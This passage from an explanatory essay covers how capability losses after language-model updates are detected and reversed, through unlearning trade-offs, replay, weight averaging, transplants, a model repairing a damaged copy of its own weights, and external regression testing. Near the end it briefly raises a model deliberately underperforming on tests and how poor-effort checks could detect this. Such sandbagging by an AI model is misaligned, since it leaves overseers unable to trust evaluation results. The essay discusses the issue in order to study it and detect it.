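Using the average rises in the table, the ratio is about 0.8 for the same topic and 0.5 for unrelated ones. Simple statistical models based on features such as the similarity between the two sets of texts accounted for 75% to 82% of the variation in this ratio on topics left out of their training, and 57% to 71% on one further topic. A developer could use such a forecast to set the permitted scores, but shouldn't accept a loss just because it was forecast. For example, a forecast of a five-point fall in medical virology may be a reason to choose another method.

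Ordinary benchmarks can miss the damage. Ko, Just and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, looked for harmless questions that the original model answered well and the unlearned one answered badly. They took keywords from the hazardous material and had another AI model write harmless questions around them. If a text explained how to mix a bomb, for example, a question might ask about mixing ingredients in cooking. They report that models that had kept most of their scores on standard tests gave answers with the lowest possible mark, often gibberish, to 75.2% of these questions. A further search produced questions on unrelated subjects, with failure rates of up to 98.7%, but it was trained to find failures, so the figure doesn't measure how often an ordinary user would meet one. When the researchers repaired the failures they had found, new ones appeared or harmful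 answers returned.

Unlearning is difficult partly because it has to separate two uses of the same knowledge. In *ConceptGuard*, Kale and Harris (2026) taught models harmful and harmless uses of 68 concepts, such as encryption, and then tried to remove the harmful ones. They scored each model on the helpfulness of its answers to harmless requests minus the harmfulness of its answers to harmful ones. On Llama 3.1 8B, the best of four methods scored 0.31 (0.52 for helpfulness minus 0.21 for harm). A copy that had never learned the harmful uses scored 0.62 (0.67 minus 0.05). Gradient ascent cut harm to 0.08 but also cut helpfulness from 0.59 to 0.22.

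More selective unlearning methods disrupt general performance less. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (Sondej and Yang, 2025) reports 30 times less disruption than with the best earlier method tested. Ronchetti records which directions a layer uses for harmless questions on the same subject, then blocks any change to the weights along them. In the edited layers, 8% of the directions held 95% of that activity, leaving most directions available for unlearning. Qwen3.5-4B's compliance with hazardous requests fell from 22.5% to 3.9%, and it scored 100% on matched harmless questions, though that test was easy enough that a perfect score could hide a moderate loss. On a Gemma model of similar size, compliance fell only from 30.6% to 23.3%.

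Developers can also plan for removal before they train the model. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that filtering text about biological threats out of the pre-training data had only minor effects on general abilities. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on Wikipedia so that biology articles changed only a reserved set of weights. They then set those weights to zero. For any given level of knowledge in neighbouring subjects such as medicine and chemistry, this removed more biology knowledge than filtering did, but it slowed the learning of everything else by about 6%.

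*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes models with separate modules for virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics that a developer can switch off. In models of up to five billion weights, general ability stayed close to that of an ordinary model. This is the cleanest arrangement so far for monitoring, because an evaluator can test the same model with a module on and off, and any difference outside the module's subject is unplanned damage.

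### Getting an ability back

Unlike a doctor treating Alzheimer's, a developer has at least four ways to recover a lost ability:

| Remedy | What it requires | What happens to the newer abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Restore an old checkpoint | The saved file | The model loses them all |
| Repeat the update with old data mixed in | Old data or a substitute, and another round of training | The model usually keeps most of them |
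| Average the old and new weights | Both checkpoints | The model keeps part of them |
| Transplant parts of the old version | Two versions with matching parts | Largely unknown |

Restoring an earlier checkpoint is the only certain way to recover the lost abilities, and withdrawing a release, as OpenAI did with its GPT-4o update, does the same. A company that needs the new abilities can keep both versions running and send some requests to the old one. The insurance company could do this easily, because software can recognise a letter in Portuguese. Choosing which requests to send is harder when the losses are scattered. Sheng and Lu tried to predict which individual answers an update would lose. The new model's confidence was the best predictor on multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics, while on harder mathematics and programming, measures of how far the two versions disagreed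 more often improved the predictions.

Mixing old data into the training, known as replay, is better at preventing losses than reversing them. In the brain rot experiment, training after the damage recovered only part of the lost ability. *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (2026) found that models kept a substantial amount of their earlier knowledge when old data made up only 10% of the mixture.

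A developer who no longer has the old training data can use text generated by the model instead. *Forgetting in Language Models* describes training a small Llama model to write code for designing computer chips. Penalising changes in the model's predictions on text it had generated itself almost eliminated the losses on general tests. Ordinary training on another developer's pre-training data made the losses worse, probably because the model had to learn that data as well.

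How much old data to use is a matter of trade-offs. Thede, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Replay on Demand*, found that more replay meant less forgetting but also less learning, because old text took up space in a fixed training budget. Their method chooses between old and new passages as training goes on:

score of an old passage = loss now − loss of the original model

score of a new passage = loss now − loss of a model already trained on the new material

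If the loss on a Portuguese passage has risen from 2.2 to 2.6, the passage scores 0.4. A legal passage with a loss of 1.5, which a specialised model gets down to 1.2, scores 0.3, so the model trains on the Portuguese passage next. In effect, the method monitors the model continuously and uses the results to choose its training data. When a 12-billion-weight model learned legal text with a fixed 10% of old data, its general test scores dropped by 6.7 points. This method reduced the drop to 4.9 points, which is still serious, for the same amount of legal learning.

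Replay can even help with the new task. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) found that mixing in general text helped as much as having 1.87 times the instruction data, or 1.49 times the mathematics data. These results may differ from those of Thede and colleagues because the replayed text replaced earlier general training here, but displaced the new material in their experiments.

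Averaging needs no training at all. If λ is the share given to the new version:

averaged weights = (1 − λ) × old weights + λ × new weights

If harm to the old task grows with the square of the distance the weights move, averaging the original and retrained models halves that distance and removes three-quarters of the harm. By the same reasoning, the model keeps three-quarters of its gain on the new task. In practice, Thede and colleagues found that averaged models learned the new material well but forgot substantially more than models trained with replay. *Model Merging* (2026) describes averaging as a common but less systematically studied way to recover general skills. *ACLArena* (2026) extends it to a series of training stages and tries giving more weight to the stages whose abilities came out weakest. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) averaged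 checkpoints from the end of a single training run, found only small gains, and kept the unaveraged model.

Transplanting has the weakest evidence. In *Beyond Learning*, Yoon, Yoo and colleagues (2026) copied selected blocks of weights from a better version of a model into a worse one, and proposed this as a fast way to undo a harmful update. In their most striking result, the worse model's accuracy on mathematics rose from 6% to 12% when the donor scored only 8%, which they call a recovery of 300%. But the test had only 50 problems, so the worse model went from three right answers to six, and the donor had four. They also tried five transplant sizes on those same problems and reported the best one. With longer answers, a weak Gemma model rose from 6% to 14%, while its donor scored 30%. They tested only mathematics, so the effect on other abilities is unknown.

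### A model that repaired a damaged copy of itself

*Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, November 2026) describes a model that repaired deliberate damage to a copy of itself without any training. The researchers copied Qwen3.5 27B, an open model with 27 billion weights, and replaced eight rows of one block of the copy's weights with strong random noise. The damaged copy solved none of 200 mathematics problems, while the original solved 58.5%. The researchers then gave the undamaged model access to the copy's weights, told it only that some values were corrupted, and let it write code and run tests.

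The model compared the largest weight in each block with the median weight. The largest was 1,397 times the median in the damaged block, a far higher ratio than in any other. The model capped the extreme values in that block and, as a precaution, in 19 others. The copy then solved 33% of the problems. When the researchers applied only the change to the damaged block, the copy solved 55%, so the precaution had lowered its score by 22 percentage points. The repair also worked on picture tasks that the model had not used to find it, where the copy regained 83% of the original's accuracy. Three smaller models from the same family failed to repair their own copies.

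This is impressive, but the damaged model didn't cure itself, because a healthy copy did all the diagnosis. Anyone who has a healthy copy can usually use that instead. The damage was also unusually easy to see because it left a value 1,397 times too large. An update that makes a model lose its Portuguese changes a great many weights slightly, without leaving such an obvious error.

Before the repair test, the researchers tried weaker damage on 24 easy problems, with four answers each. The undamaged model got 69.8% right. It got 70.8% with noise at 20 times the normal spread of the weights, and 66.7% at 60 times, which is three fewer correct answers than the undamaged model. At 200 times it got none right. The researchers used the strongest noise for the repair test because weaker noise did too little harm. The study therefore shows repair after total collapse and doesn't cover the partial,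 local losses that updates usually cause.

The same model also edited its own undamaged weights, and its best edit raised its accuracy on new problems by 6.6 points. An edit like that is another kind of update, so an evaluator would have to retest the model.

### Who should run the tests

A doctor didn't cause the patient's dementia and has little to gain from overlooking it. A developer who has spent months on an update wants to release it, and usually also chooses the questions, the baseline and how large a drop counts as a decline. Even without cheating, the developer can get a flattering result by dropping a test that seems outdated, comparing the update with a weak earlier version, or declaring in advance that "some loss of general knowledge" is acceptable, which is vague enough to excuse almost any loss.

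Testing your own work on your own questions can mislead even without a commercial motive. In an earlier session, the model studied by Fan and colleagues found an edit that raised its accuracy by 7.3 points on the practice problems it had used to develop it. The gain was 1.1 points in a separate evaluation, for which the researchers had fixed the problems, the statistical test and the threshold in advance. Longer answers in the second evaluation may explain part of the difference, but choosing an edit by its score on certain problems also inflates that score.

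Outside testers have less reason than the developer to hope for a good result. They can keep their questions from the developer, which also protects against leaks into the training data, and they can apply the same thresholds to competing companies. Customers also have more reason to believe them.

Developers have every checkpoint and the contents of every update, so they can bisect the checkpoints to find where a decline began, measure held-out loss during training, and test the abilities that an update is most likely to harm. An outsider who can only send questions to the finished product can do none of this, and often can't tell whether a new version has new weights or only new instructions. Internal testers can also stop a bad update before anyone uses it, but OpenAI released the GPT-4o update despite its own testers' unease, so better-informed testing would not have been enough.

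That case suggests dividing the work. The developer can run most of the tests because it is better placed to do so, but it should file its list of permitted losses and its thresholds with an outside body before each update. The outside body would keep some private questions and run them on both the old and new checkpoints. This requires access to old checkpoints, which the developer may be reluctant to give. Without that access, the outside body can compare only the versions it happened to test while each was on sale.

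### Whether ordinary regression testing already does this

Software engineers could object that they don't need a theory of dementia to detect this kind of decline. They have long rerun a fixed set of tests after every change to a program, a practice called regression testing. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) already applies it to language models. The paper proposes a frozen set of tests that runs automatically whenever the model, the prompts or the underlying documents change. Evaluators then compare the results with earlier baselines and accept the update or roll it back.

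The objection is largely right. Fixed tests, saved baselines, bisection and rollback come from software engineering. The tools for judging small changes come from statistics, and a good engineer could add error bars and a running total without knowing about dementia research. But researchers have borrowed directly from the clinic at least once. Sheng and Lu cite a 2026 paper by Cacioli that adapts the reliable change index to language models.

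The clinical model helps where a language model behaves least like a conventional program. A failed test in traditional software usually means the code has a fault to fix. But a model whose translation score drops from 96 to 41 may have lost the ability, may need a different prompt, or may be deliberately underperforming. Clinicians have procedures for such cases, including giving hints to check whether a memory is still there and using tests that detect poor effort. A clinical report would list the 55 additional failed letters, as a regression report would, but it would also cover whether the Lisbon office now needs someone to check every translation.

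Clinicians also collect evidence about losses that no test covers. Under the framework for regulated software, the test set comes from core tasks and known failures, so it is likely to miss a new kind of failure. Software teams receive bug reports, but a questionnaire like the IQCODE would also reach the user in Lisbon who has been correcting the letters without reporting the errors.
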